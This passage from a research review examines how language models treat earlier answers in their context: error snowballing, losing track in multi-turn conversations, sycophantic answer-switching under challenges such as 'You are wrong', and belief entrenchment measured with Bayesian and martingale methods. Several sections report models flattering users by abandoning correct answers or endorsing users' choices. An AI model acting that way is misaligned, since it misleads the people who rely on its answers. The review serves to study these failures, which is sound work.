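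These findings seem to contradict those of Sinha and colleagues, since Qwen3 models reasoned at length in both experiments but avoided the effect in only one. A likely explanation is that the models had to use the earlier text differently in the two tasks. The running-total record contained bare numbers, which the models ignored in their reasoning. Cheng and colleagues gave the models plausible solutions and told them to check these. Thinking may therefore help much less when a model works through the faulty text first than when it can start again. Neither experiment tests this directly. If this is right, thinking offers less protection in the web shop example, where the record would normally contain a diagnosis with reasons and the engineer's question prompts the model to return to it.

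### Whether larger models are more affected

The findings on size also conflict. Sinha and colleagues report that larger models condition on their errors at least as much as smaller ones. Larger models are better at finding the likeliest continuation, and the researchers suggest this is also true when the text is full of errors. In Cheng and colleagues' results, however, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro lost only two or three points. That comparison isn't quite fair, because the researchers chose problems that were hard for open-weight models, and Gemini 3 Pro solved nearly all of them unaided, with little need for a draft. Among the open-weight models, size made almost no difference within the Nemotron and Qwen3 families, but the larger GPT-OSS model lost much less than the smaller one.

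Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, measured snowballing in long factual texts that open-weight models wrote without thinking. Anthropic's Claude, with web search, checked each claim in the texts. Chakrabarti then compared how often a false claim followed another false claim and how often one followed a true claim. In the smallest Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), a false claim was 1.08 times as likely after a false one as after a true one. In the 8-billion-parameter model it was 1.71 times as likely. Over the same range, the chance of a false claim after a true one fell from 74% to 29%. The chance of a false claim after a false one is then:

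smallest model: 74% × 1.08 ≈ 80%

8-billion model: 29% × 1.71 ≈ 50%

The larger model was more reliable in both situations, which the paper's title obscures. But a false claim raised its chance of making another by about 21 percentage points, compared with 6 for the smaller model.

Two false claims in a row can also have a common cause. A model that has little information about someone's childhood will get several facts about it wrong, whether or not the first error influences the second. Chakrabarti reduced this problem by using only texts that contained both true and false claims, but some passages within a text are still harder than others.

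In a further experiment, Chakrabarti used a stronger model to intervene while a weaker one wrote. Where the two diverged sharply, the method lowered the probability of words on which their disagreement was far from average. After a first false claim, this cut the rate of further false claims by 35% to 74% across six models, so the choice of words after an error evidently affects how many more follow. Isolating the effect of the error itself, however, would require replacing the first false claim with a true one and letting the model continue.

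The three studies are easier to reconcile if one separates how many errors a model makes from how strongly it reacts to them. Larger models make fewer errors, so they have less bad text of their own to continue, but there is little evidence that size alone makes them less sensitive to the errors they still make.

### When a task arrives in pieces

In the examples so far, the earlier errors were wrong totals, solutions or claims, and the models received no new information that could have corrected them. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, by Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), is closer to the web shop example. The researchers took 600 complete instructions from six kinds of task, including coding, database queries and school mathematics, and split each into short pieces. In one problem, Jay can build 20 snowballs an hour but 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the model must work out how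 long it will take him to have 60. In the split version, a simulated user first asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, then reveals at most one more piece per turn.

Across more than 200,000 simulated conversations, fifteen models scored an average of 39% lower on split instructions than on complete ones. When the researchers gave them all the pieces at once as a list, the models kept 95% of their original performance, so the rewording explains little of the drop. The models' best runs got only somewhat worse, but the gap between their best and worst runs more than doubled. OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, both reasoning models, did no better than the rest.

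Laban and colleagues blame premature answers for part of this. In coding and mathematics, conversations averaged a score of 30.9 when the model first attempted an answer in the first fifth of the turns, and 64.4 when it waited until the last fifth. Models that answered early scored lower even though they had more chances to be right, since a conversation continued after a wrong attempt and ended after a correct one. But the models chose when to answer, and they may have answered early on problems that looked simple but were not, so the timing may partly reflect difficulty. Correct programs were also 27% longer when the instructions were split across a conversation than when they were given all at once, which suggests that the models kept parts of their old attempts instead of starting again.

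*Breaking Contextual Inertia* (2026) describes a similar tendency, which it calls contextual inertia, for models to keep following earlier reasoning after new information has made it obsolete. Models' final answers resembled their previous replies about as closely after a bad conversation as after a good one. In *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents*, Wan, Cao and colleagues (2026) found that agents imitate their own earlier replies, treating them as worked examples. They linked this to attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens when it computes the next one.

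These are correlations, but *Lost with a Map* (2026) reports an intervention. It examined errors in which a model used a value that the conversation had explicitly replaced. Hiding the old value corrected 17 of 29 such errors in a small Qwen model. The researchers chose what to hide by looking at the correct answers, so the method tests what causes the errors but could not be used to fix them in practice. The experiment also covers only errors involving outdated values.

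Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, accept that performance drops but dispute the cause. They repeated the experiment on four of the six tasks, with the pieces in a logical order. GPT-5.2 fell from over 90% to 48.5%, and DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking from 94.7% to 60.8%. They argue that filling gaps with assumptions that suit a typical user is rational for a model, because people want a provisional answer more than a series of questions. They think the problem starts when the user adds a fragment meant as a correction and the model takes it as confirming what it had assumed.

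If that is what happens, it is very close to the behaviour that the strict question is about. The user's silence is also some evidence that an assumption was right, because people usually object when someone has misunderstood them. But the simulated users did not correct the models' wrong assumptions, which makes this reasonable inference misleading. Liu and colleagues did not measure how models interpreted individual fragments, however.

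Their main evidence is that accuracy recovers when a second model, the mediator, reads the conversation and rewrites the user's wishes as one complete request, which the first model then answers. This brought GPT-5.2 back up to 72.6% and DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking to 81.9%. A system that stored facts from the conversation helped much less, raising GPT-4o-mini only from 53.6% to 56.5%, so simple forgetting is probably not the main problem. But the mediator also removes the first model's earlier answers from its input, and one of the mediator's rules was to ignore the AI's responses. The continuation view also predicts a recovery when those answers are removed, so the result doesn't show which explanation is right.

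Liu and colleagues also argue that larger or better-trained models could not close the gap, because the conversation leaves out information about what the user wants. That can't be the whole explanation for this benchmark, because the user has revealed every piece by the last turn, and the models Laban and colleagues tested did nearly as well with the same pieces in a list as with the original instructions. A weaker version of the argument, that the earlier turns mislead the model about how to combine the pieces, is still plausible. One could test it by leaving a wrong answer in the conversation and having the user say plainly which assumption was wrong. Performance should recover if the cause is misunderstanding, but if the cause is continuation, much of the drop should remain, as it did with the drafts that Cheng and colleagues labelled as wrong.

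### Where continuation and defence predict different things

The views differ most clearly on text that is not presented as the model's own. If models only continue their context, an error should influence them equally whoever made it. Cheng and colleagues' drafts support part of this prediction, since other models' mistakes clearly do influence a model's output. But the influence may not be equally strong. In Kumaran and colleagues' experiment, Gemma's bias towards its first answer vanished when the prompt attributed that answer to another model.

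A supporter of the continuation view can reply that the attribution is also part of the text. In human writing, people correct a stranger's answer more readily than their own, so a model that imitates human writing might do the same. This is reasonable, but if any label can change the most likely continuation, the view no longer predicts that an answer will have the same influence whoever is said to have given it. The view then becomes hard to tell apart from the view that models defend their answers. Experiments that change only the stated author can measure the effect of attribution, but they can't show whether it comes from imitation or from something more like commitment.

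Repeated patterns unrelated to the question offer a cleaner test, because a model that continues its context should follow them, and this can't be explained as defending an earlier answer. *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (2024) notes that language models are sensitive to repeated patterns in prompts, and one of its bias tests uses a spurious pattern of squares in the example questions. Sinha and colleagues accidentally found an even simpler case, in which Gemma 3 models stopped writing out their reasoning when the earlier replies in the record contained only answers, although the prompt explicitly told them to reason step by step.

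The same idea could apply to ambiguous evidence. Suppose the record contains five unrelated incidents. In each, a log line clearly supported the diagnosis, and the reply correctly said so. The engineer then describes the web shop, mentions a colleague's theory that the database is overloaded, and pastes in the ambiguous timeout. If the model only continues its context, it should be more likely to say that the line confirms the theory than it would be without the five incidents. If it only defends its own answers, the incidents should make no difference, because the theory is the colleague's.

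## The view that models give up their answers too easily

According to this view, language models usually err by giving up their answers too easily. In the web shop example, the engineer might write "I don't think it's the database" without giving a reason, and the model would apologise and blame the network link instead. This is sycophancy, because the model follows the user rather than the evidence. If sycophancy is the main fault, the model is more likely to drop its diagnosis too soon than to misread an ambiguous log line as support for it.

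### How training could teach agreement

Once a model has learned to predict text, developers usually train it further on human judgements, a process called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare two replies to the same prompt and choose the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict these choices, and the developers then train the assistant to write replies that score well. If people sometimes prefer a reply that agrees with them to one that corrects them, the reward model may learn to score agreement slightly higher. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) traces this bias from the comparisons to the scores and then to the assistant's behaviour. It notes that earlier evidence that RLHF amplifies sycophancy was mostly observational.

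A slight preference for agreement can have a large effect. Suppose people choose the agreeing reply 55% of the time, which is odds of 11 to 9. In the idealized case, the standard form of this training multiplies the model's odds of agreeing by 11/9 raised to some power, and that power is higher the harder the developer pushes for good scores. At a power of 10, the odds grow by a factor of about 7.4, so a model that used to agree 25% of the time would agree about 71% of the time.

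If models agree in order to please, they should agree less when the user will not see the reply. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad tested this in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) by telling four OpenAI and Anthropic models either that the user would see their answer or that only an independent grader would. A user's false claim shifted the answers about equally in both cases. The models also followed a false claim far more often when it came from an apparently credible source than when it came from the user. Shapira and colleagues conclude that sycophancy is one case of a general readiness to revise answers in response to claims in the context. Training on approval could still have caused this habit, which could persist even when the user will not see the answer.

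The results also show that resisting suggestions is not the same as good judgement. Claude Opus 5 resisted the user's suggestion much more often than Claude Sonnet 5, adopting it in 21% of cases compared with 78%. But when a source described as reliable made the same suggestion, Opus still adopted it in only 27% of cases, compared with 98% for Sonnet, although the suggestion was correct in half of the questions.

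### Challenges that carry no evidence

In *Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models*, He, Ramachandran and colleagues (2025) asked models a question and then repeated "Think again", "Are you sure?" or "You are wrong" for nine turns. On mathematical word problems, "You are wrong" lowered the accuracy of GPT-4.1-nano from 31.5% to a low of 19.1%, and that of Gemini 1.5 Flash from 41.0% to a low of 29.1%. "Are you sure?" lowered each model's accuracy by about 5 points. When the researchers repeated the question to Gemini without any challenge, its accuracy changed by only 0.2 to 2.8 points, so repetition alone explains little of the loss.

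Both models got most of these problems wrong at first, and many of the answers they gave up may have been close to guesses. Guessing is a less plausible explanation for Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose accuracy fell from 80.4% to 50.0% over five turns that combined "You are wrong" with a rewording of the question. GPT-4o lost only about 5 points under the same treatment, on general-knowledge questions.

A challenge can also help, because a model may correct a wrong answer. If *a* is the share of answers that are right at first, *k* the share of right answers the model abandons and *c* the share of wrong answers it corrects, then:

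change in accuracy = (1 − *a*) × *c* − *a* × *k*

The change is zero when *a* equals *c* / (*c* + *k*). A challenge raises accuracy that starts below that level and lowers accuracy that starts above it. This explains why GPT-4.1-nano, which started at about 10% on a set of very hard questions, gained about 2 points. He and colleagues also use *c* / (*c* + *k*) for the level at which accuracy would settle if the challenges never stopped.

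Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, found that the balance between abandoning right answers and correcting wrong ones depends on how much the model may write before it settles on an answer. With at most 96 tokens for its reply to a challenge, the small model Qwen3-4B abandoned 8.4% of its right answers and corrected 12.3% of its wrong ones, and its accuracy barely changed. With 1,024 tokens, it abandoned 13.6% but corrected 43.2%, and accuracy rose by 5.7 points. Studies that allow only short replies may therefore make models look worse than they are. Even with the longer replies, though, Qwen3-4B abandoned 11.3% of the right answers in which it had at least 90% confidence. Lee tested no model above 8 billion parameters.

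Larger models that reason before answering vary widely in how easily they give up correct answers. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks*, put 700 multiple-choice questions to nine of them and followed each correct answer with eight challenges in random order. These included an insult, an appeal to majority opinion, a claim of expertise and the suggestion of a particular wrong answer. GPT-5.1 gave up its answer at least once on 33 of the 578 questions it had got right, while Claude 4.5 did so on 347 of 664. In half of those cases, Claude stayed wrong for two or more rounds and then returned to the right answer. Eight of the nine models were more consistent than GPT-4o, which does not reason at length. Suggesting a particular wrong answer was the most or second most effective challenge for every model, and the claim of expertise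 was the least effective overall.

### Giving way when unsure

Switching answers after an objection can be reasonable if a model was unsure of its first answer. To account for this, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, sampled a model's answer to each question 50 or 100 times and counted the model as certain if it always chose the same option. They then offered it a new, wrong option. GPT-5.4 switched in 5.5% of cases when it was certain and 21.9% when it was not on economics questions, and in 13.9% and 29.9% on business questions. Uncertainty evidently explains part of the switching, but a model that gives the same answer in all 50 samples has little reason to switch just because someone mentions another option.

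Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, varied how hard it was to check the user's claim. Eight recent models, with reasoning turned off, faced a user who insisted on a wrong answer for three turns. The models adopted that answer in only 1.3% of conversations about easily checked facts. In logic puzzles, they adopted it 6.4% of the time when a single clue refuted it and 48.0% when refuting it took 12 or 16 clues. On the harder puzzles, models adopted the wrong answer 3.5% of the time if they could reliably solve the puzzle on their own and 35.5% if they could not. With reasoning at its maximum, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna solved nearly all of these puzzles and never adopted the user's answer.

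These results narrow the view considerably, because current models seldom give up an answer they can work out. Most of the apparent exceptions come from models that had no sound answer to begin with. When nothing can settle a question, training seems to determine how models respond. On personal choices, the same eight models endorsed the user's choice in 77.0% of conversations. The web shop diagnosis falls between the puzzles and the personal choices. It has a true answer, but the model can't work it out from a complaint and one ambiguous log line, so a user could probably talk the model out of its diagnosis easily.

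Illingworth's *I Told ChatGPT I Was a Scientist* (2026) describes a report by UNESCO and University College London in which all 15 models tested gave up a significant share of their correct answers about climate, mostly at the first objection. This seems far worse than 1.3%, but the report gives no results for individual models, and its challenges included arguments with invented evidence, which a model may take longer to refute than a bare claim.

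### The same disagreement side by side

In *Challenging the Evaluator*, Kim and Khashabi (2025) tested how an objection's place in a conversation affects a model's response, separately from the objection's content. They collected multiple-choice questions on which two models disagreed. In one condition, a model gave its answer and then received the other model's full reasoning as a follow-up from the user. In the other, it acted as a judge, seeing both answers at once and choosing which was more accurate. About half of the original answers were right.

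Seven of the eight models accepted the rival answer more often in conversation than when judging. On average, they gave up 45% of their correct answers in conversation and 31% when judging. For Llama 3.3 70B the figures were 80% and 43%, and for GPT-4.1 they were 24% and 13%. GPT-4o mini accepted the rival answer more often when judging. The models also separated good objections from bad ones better when judging. The share of wrong answers they replaced exceeded the share of right answers they gave up by 24.6 points when judging and 21.1 points in conversation.

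This counts against the view that models defend their answers. A model that did so should favour its answer more when the answer appears as its own previous turn than when it is one of two candidates, but most of these models favoured it less. The social setting may not be the only cause, though, because the rival answer also comes last in conversation, and models may give more weight to whatever they read most recently.

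Every rebuttal came last, so order can't explain the effect of wording. When the user wrote that the answer "should be" the rival option, without giving reasons, models abandoned 76% of their correct answers. When a neutrally worded request to assess the reasoning contained only the rival answer, they abandoned 16%. Adding the full reasoning to the neutral request raised that to 45%, so reasons mattered too.

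Models also give up correct answers when no user openly disagrees with them. In *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) showed models an argument for a wrong option without mentioning any user who believed it. With reasoning turned off, GPT-5.1 abandoned 23.4% of its correct answers, and the small Llama-3.1-8B abandoned 97.3%. A plausible argument is some evidence even if it is mistaken, so these switches fit overreaction to opposing information better than a tendency to please users.

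### Drift and internal uncertainty

Models also change position over long exchanges in which nobody challenges a particular answer. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, recorded models' positions, had them debate or read, and then asked again. GPT-5 changed sides on 54.7% of moral dilemmas and safety questions after ten rounds of debate with another model, and Claude 4 Sonnet on 24.9%. On a scale from 0 to 100, GPT-5 moved an average of 29 points away from its starting side. Grok 4 changed sides on 27.2% of political questions after reading long texts from the opposing camp. When models chose their own material by searching the web, they changed sides only 1.7% to 10.8% of the time.

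Belief entrenchment is a tendency for later changes to go in the direction of the starting belief, so it would have moved the models the other way. But these questions have no agreed answers, so changing sides isn't necessarily a mistake. Part of the movement may also be noise, because when an answer is near one end of the scale, a random change will usually move it towards the middle.

Qi and Lerman (2026), in *Confident but Conflicted*, examined whether a model's internal uncertainty predicts when it gives way. Four models rated 12 health claims on a seven-point scale and then read a counterclaim. Its source ranged from an anonymous Reddit user to the World Health Organization, and its evidence from a small pilot study to a large randomised trial, with each graded from 1 to 4. The researchers scored persuasion as follows:

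trust elasticity = steps moved towards the counterclaim / (source grade × evidence grade)

The paper reports near-immunity on clearly false claims, where the four models' averages ranged from 0.02 to 0.26. But Llama 3.3 70B, at 0.26, may have shifted a little almost every time, since a model that moved one step under all 16 combinations of source and evidence would average 0.27. On defensible claims worded too absolutely, Llama's average was 0.73. No model showed a consistent tendency to harden its position in response to the counterclaim.

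The link with uncertainty is weak. In Qwen3.5-9B, persuasion was greater where the model's stated confidence exceeded the certainty implied by its token probabilities, with a correlation of 0.18. In Llama, persuasion correlated at 0.19 with how much the spread of the model's token probabilities changed under persuasion. These correlations account for only 3% to 4% of the variation. Llama's measure compares the model before and after the attempt, so it can't predict which answers the model will give up.

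### Whether this contradicts the defence view

A model can both favor an answer it already gave and give it up too easily. Kumaran and colleagues found that Gemma was more confident in its earlier answer when that answer was visible, but overreacted to opposing advice by a factor of 2.58. They attribute the two effects to separate mechanisms.

Suppose the model starts at 3 to 1 for the database and wrongly counts the ambiguous timeout as 1.5 to 1 in its favour, raising the odds to 4.5 to 1, or 82%. The engineer then says that the database is probably fine. If that remark should count 2 to 1 against the database but the model counts it 6 to 1, the odds fall to 0.75 to 1, or 43%, and the model switches to the network link. A fair reader would have ignored the timeout, counted the remark correctly, and ended at 60% for the database. Anyone who looked only at the final answer would call the model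 sycophantic and miss that it had also misread the timeout as support for its first answer.

The table shows how each view expects confidence in the earlier answer to change.

| Input | Models defend answers | Models continue text | Models give way | Tested so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | up | up | no change | yes, by Kumaran and colleagues |
| Unclear | up | up | no change, or down if it suggests doubt | not directly |
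| Supporting | up too far | up too far | up too far if the user agrees | only with the answer hidden |
| Opposing | down too little | down too little | down too far | yes, with conflicting results |
| Social pressure | little change | depends on the training text | down | yes, by He, Li, Yang and colleagues and others |

If it is reasonable for an earlier answer to influence how someone reads ambiguous evidence, a rational reader's value in the second row would also rise, but only to the extent that the earlier answer is informative.

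The findings on opposing input conflict most for GPT-5.1. It got nearly all the weakening facts wrong in Sadhu and colleagues' default-reasoning puzzles, yet gave up nearly a quarter of its correct answers when Nikeghbal and colleagues showed it an argument. This may be because the argument supported a specific rival answer, whereas a puzzle fact leaves the model to work out what follows. That would fit Li and colleagues' experiment, in which suggested wrong answers swayed models. A timeout in a log doesn't come with a rival diagnosis, so a model that gives in easily to users might still take the timeout as support for its own.

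An experimenter testing the unclear row has to keep social pressure out of the test. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a plain "Are you sure?" changed 4% to 11% of answers, so even "What about this?" beside the log line could lower confidence and hide a biased reading. Presenting the line as output from a monitoring tool, without comment, would be safer. Asking for the model's confidence may also interfere, because Huang, Kwak and An (2026) found in *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Belief?* that models yielded to persuasion sooner when they had to state their confidence. The experimenter could avoid this by asking each question in a separate copy of the conversation.

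## The view that an earlier answer may rightly colour ambiguous evidence

On this view, a model that has diagnosed a fault isn't always wrong to let that diagnosis affect how it reads the next log line. Anyone interpreting unclear information has to rely on what they already think, and an earlier answer may be a good guide. But the view depends on a distinction between reasonable interpretation and bias. Economists and psychologists have mostly worked out how to draw that distinction for people, and much of their work applies to models.

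### Judging a report by whether it fits

The Slate Star Codex post *Confirmation Bias As Misfire Of Normal Bayesian Reasoning* (2020) gives an example. A friend in Berkeley says a coyote walked past her house, and the author believes her because coyotes live in the hills nearby. If the same friend reported a polar bear, the author would assume she was mistaken, lying or hallucinating.

Bayes' rule gives the same result, even though this looks like confirmation bias. Suppose the friend is 100 times as likely to report an animal that was there as one that wasn't. If the odds of a coyote were 1 to 10 beforehand, her report raises them to 10 to 1. If the odds of a polar bear were 1 to 1,000,000, her report raises them only to 1 to 10,000. The likelihood ratio is 100 in both cases, so the difference comes only from the starting odds.

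Reasonable people can also disagree about how reliable a source is. Suppose the engineer with the broken web shop runs a diagnostic tool that has an even chance of working. A working tool always names the true cause, while a broken one names the database or the network link at random. The tool names the link. The probability of that report is 3/4 if the link is at fault and 1/4 if the database is, so the report favours the link by 3 to 1.

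A reader who started at 75% for the database should now be at 50%, and should think the tool is probably broken, with only a one-in-three chance that it works. A reader who started at 75% for the link should rise to 90% and put the chance that the tool works at 60%. The two readers disagree about whether the tool works, although both gave its report the same weight.

The first reader would make an error by reassessing the same report with this lower opinion of the tool. If the tool has only a one-in-three chance of working, its report favours the link by 2 to 1, and the reader ends at 60% for the database instead of 50%. The reader has then counted the prior belief twice, first to distrust the tool and again, through that distrust, to discount the evidence against the belief. However, the reader may rightly trust the tool less in a later, unrelated outage.

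Rabin and Schrag (1999), in *First Impressions Matter*, draw the same distinction for ambiguous evidence. A teacher grading an unclear exam answer can reasonably consider how well the student knows the subject. But if the teacher gives two students different grades for comparable answers, the difference in grades is not further evidence that one student is better. Rabin and Schrag note that Lord, Ross and Lepper said something similar about their death penalty experiment. Students could reasonably let their beliefs affect how they rated the two studies, and their only mistake was using those ratings to strengthen the beliefs.

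In the web shop example, the timeout is equally probable under both faults. A model that is 75% sure the database is at fault should therefore be 75% sure that the database caused this particular timeout. But if it then counts that interpretation as new 3:1 evidence for the database, its odds rise from 3:1 to 9:1, or 90%. An experimenter who asks "What caused this timeout?" could mistake an unbiased model for a biased one, because the right answer depends on the model's prior belief. Asking for the likelihood ratio, which doesn't depend on that belief, avoids the problem.

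### How counting the prior twice adds up

Rabin and Schrag also calculated what happens when a reader keeps misreading evidence. Their imaginary reader starts undecided between two hypotheses and receives a series of signals, each of which points to the truth with probability *θ*. Once the reader leans one way, they misread each opposing signal as a supporting one with probability *q*, without noticing. If the reader leans towards the wrong hypothesis, the next signal will seem to support it with this probability:

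(1 − *θ*) + *q* × *θ*

The first term covers misleading signals, and the second covers correct signals that the reader misreads. When their sum exceeds one half, more evidence tends to make the reader more certain of the wrong hypothesis. With signals that are right 75% of the time, this happens once *q* exceeds 1/3. At *q* = 1/2, the reader has about a 13% chance of becoming permanently certain of the wrong hypothesis, even with unlimited evidence.

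Rabin and Schrag's calculation also implies that readers who have recently changed their minds tend to be underconfident in their new view, because they misread some of the evidence for it while they still held the old one. A model with this bias that switched from the database to the link would be too unsure of the link.

Every signal in this calculation favours one hypothesis, so the calculation describes the misreading of clear evidence. Fryer, Harms and Jackson (2017), in *Updating Beliefs when Evidence is Open to Interpretation*, add signals that occur equally often under both hypotheses. In what they call double updating, a reader interprets each unclear signal according to the currently favoured hypothesis, remembers only that interpretation, and then updates on it as if the signal had been clear.

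In their example, one reader starts at 75% for hypothesis A and another at 25%. Both then see three signals for A, one for B and three unclear ones. Each clear signal counts 2 to 1 in favour of the hypothesis it supports. The table compares double updating with a fair reading, which ignores the unclear signals.

| Starting confidence in A | After a fair reading | After double updating |
|---|---|---|
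| 75% | 92% | 99% |
| 25% | 57% | 14% |

The second reader should have changed sides but became more certain of B. If less than a quarter of the signals in this example were unclear, both readers would eventually learn the truth, even if they always read unclear signals as support for the side they already favoured.

Fryer and colleagues regard the habit as partly reasonable. Someone who has to act on each unclear signal at once does best by following the likelier hypothesis, and the problem comes from later forgetting that the signal was unclear. A language model is in a better position because the conversation usually still contains the original log line. It loses this advantage if the developer's software replaces old turns with a summary that keeps only "the log pointed to the database".

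To test the theory, Fryer and colleagues gave 608 people online six research summaries about climate change and six about the death penalty. Some summaries clearly supported one side and others were ambiguous. People at opposite extremes of prior belief differed by 0.8 standard deviations in how they interpreted the summaries. More than half of the participants moved further from the average belief on at least one topic, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds, because random changes in people's answers would often produce the same result. Views on climate change became significantly more spread out, while views on the death penalty did not.

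Language models don't seem to treat all uninformative text as support. In *From Evidence to Belief*, Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025) gave two older OpenAI models trivia questions, either alone or with a passage about a different question. The irrelevant passage lowered GPT-3.5's average stated confidence from 83% to 69% and GPT-4o's from 92% to 88%. A fair reader's confidence would have stayed the same. But the models had given no earlier answer that could colour their reading of the passage, and the passage didn't look like evidence for any answer.

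### When the same evidence should move two readers apart

Counting the prior twice can make people with opposing views disagree more after seeing the same evidence, but sound reasoning can also do this. *Belief polarization is not always irrational* (Jern, Chang and Kemp, 2014) describes two doctors who disagree about which of two diseases a patient has. A test shows high cholesterol, and each becomes surer of their own diagnosis. This is reasonable if high cholesterol points to the first disease in patients with low blood sugar and to the second in patients with high blood sugar, and the doctors also disagree about the patient's blood sugar.

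Jern and colleagues worked out when the same evidence can move two people's beliefs in opposite directions. If the two agree on how probable the evidence is under each hypothesis, they have the same likelihood ratio, so their beliefs can only move in the same direction. Their beliefs can move in opposite directions only if a third factor affects the evidence other than through the hypothesis, and they disagree about that factor.

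Jern and colleagues apply this to the death penalty experiment. Suppose Alice is 80% sure that the death penalty deters murder but thinks there is only a 20% chance that most experts agree. Bob is only 20% sure that it deters murder but thinks there is an 80% chance that most experts believe it does. Both suspect that when the experts are wrong, their bias distorts research, so each has a reason to dismiss a study that contradicts their own view. Under the probabilities that Jern and colleagues chose, reading one study for deterrence and one against makes Alice 88% sure of deterrence and Bob 12% sure.

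They present this only as a possibility that the original experiment didn't rule out. When they drew the probabilities in such problems at random, the two readers' beliefs moved apart in only about 5% to 12% of trials. Reasonable polarisation is therefore uncommon but not extremely rare, and it requires a particular combination of beliefs. Fryer and colleagues add that no experiment can refute Bayesian updating entirely, because one can always suppose that participants had a richer set of background beliefs that made their reactions rational. That explanation is worth little unless someone can specify those beliefs and check whether people hold them.

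Noor and Yang describe more specific background beliefs. Their reader has been told how a source works but thinks its reports might actually come from another process. They define confirmatory reading of mixed evidence as becoming more confident in one side after seeing one report for each, from a source that is equally accurate about both.

Suppose the diagnostic tool is supposed to be right 80% of the time, whichever fault is present, but the reader thinks there is an even chance that someone has rigged it to always blame the link. The reader then expects it to name the database 40% of the time if the database is at fault and 10% of the time if the link is. The probability of getting one report of each kind, in a given order, is:

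database at fault: 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24

link at fault: 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09

The balanced pair therefore favours the database by 8 to 3. To someone who suspects a slant towards the link, a report naming the database is stronger evidence than one naming the link. Noor and Yang show that if everyone has the same suspicion, mixed evidence pushes everyone the same way, whatever they believed before. Both camps can feel confirmed only if people's suspicions depend on their beliefs, for example because each side suspects the source of favouring the other.

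This makes the experiment with two copies of a conversation record more informative than most experiments on people. The same model reads both copies with the same background knowledge and expectations, so only the earlier answer differs. If the model gives the timeout a different likelihood ratio in each copy, anyone who calls the difference rational has to identify what information about the timeout the model got from the earlier answer.

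An earlier answer can sometimes carry information that is missing from the rest of the record. The model may have blamed the database after long reasoning about a surge in traffic, and timeouts during a surge may be more typical of an overloaded database. If the record keeps the answer but drops the reasoning, the answer is the only trace of the surge, and the model can rightly use it to interpret the timeout. A single letter that Gemma sampled without reasoning, as in Kumaran and colleagues' experiment, carries no such information. Experimenters could therefore test the view by giving the model all the background facts in both copies. The earlier answer would then add no information, so any remaining effect on how the model reads the timeout would be a bias.

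### Predicting the next change of mind

Another approach doesn't require agreement on how much a piece of evidence should count. A rational reader can't predict which way they will next change their mind. If the engineer expects to be surer of the database tomorrow, whatever the logs show, she should already be surer of it today.

Suppose she is 75% sure that the database is the cause and is about to run a check that will favour one cause or the other by 2 to 1. Her confidence has a 58% chance of rising to 86% and a 42% chance of falling to 60%. Weighted by those chances, its average after the check is still 75%. Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a martingale.

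He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, use the idea to measure belief entrenchment in language models. They take a model's starting and final belief on many questions, each as a probability from 0 to 1, and fit a straight line:

change in belief = *M* × starting belief + constant + error

The slope *M*, called the Martingale Score, should be 0 for a rational reader. A positive score means that high starting beliefs tend to rise relative to low ones.

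For example, suppose a model's beliefs on four questions start at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 and end at 0.1, 0.35, 0.65 and 0.9. The changes are −0.1, −0.05, +0.05 and +0.1. The average starting belief is 0.5 and the average change is 0, so the slope is:

numerator: (−0.3)(−0.1) + (−0.1)(−0.05) + (0.1)(0.05) + (0.3)(0.1) = 0.07

denominator: 0.09 + 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.20

*M* = 0.07 / 0.20 = 0.35

He and colleagues tested GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and V3, Gemini 2.0 Flash and two Llama 4 models, all now well behind the most capable models. The models forecast real events, gave opinions on contested statements from the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, and decided whether a conference should accept a research paper. They either reasoned step by step or debated a copy of themselves, and were given no special instruction, told to consider that they might be wrong, or told to argue only for their existing belief.

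With step-by-step reasoning, 51 of the 54 combinations of model, instruction and subject had positive scores. The scores, each for a single step of reasoning, averaged 0.037 for forecasts, 0.086 for paper decisions and 0.103 for ChangeMyView. At 0.037, the gap between beliefs of 0.2 and 0.8 would grow by about 2 percentage points in one step, and from 60 points to about 86 over ten steps if the score stayed the same. Debate produced less entrenchment overall. DeepSeek R1, the only model in the group trained to reason at length, showed less entrenchment than the others.

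Setups with higher Martingale Scores made less accurate forecasts. The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 or 0), so always forecasting 50% gives 0.25. Setups with a Martingale Score near 0 did slightly better than that, while those at about 0.04 did worse. The link held when the researchers controlled for differences between models, instructions and ways of reasoning. It is still a correlation across setups, and the researchers acknowledge that they did not demonstrate the same link for decisions on research papers.

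### What a positive score can and cannot show

A model can get a positive score without being biased towards its earlier answers if its first beliefs were too cautious. If the events that the model put at 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% in the example really happen 10%, 35%, 65% and 90% of the time, its revisions are exactly right, but its score is still 0.35. Excess caution is unlikely to be the main explanation for the forecasting results, since useful corrections should have gone with better forecasts rather than worse ones. However, reasoning did move the models' beliefs slightly closer to the truth on average. For ChangeMyView, where the scores were highest, no one can check whether the first beliefs were too cautious.

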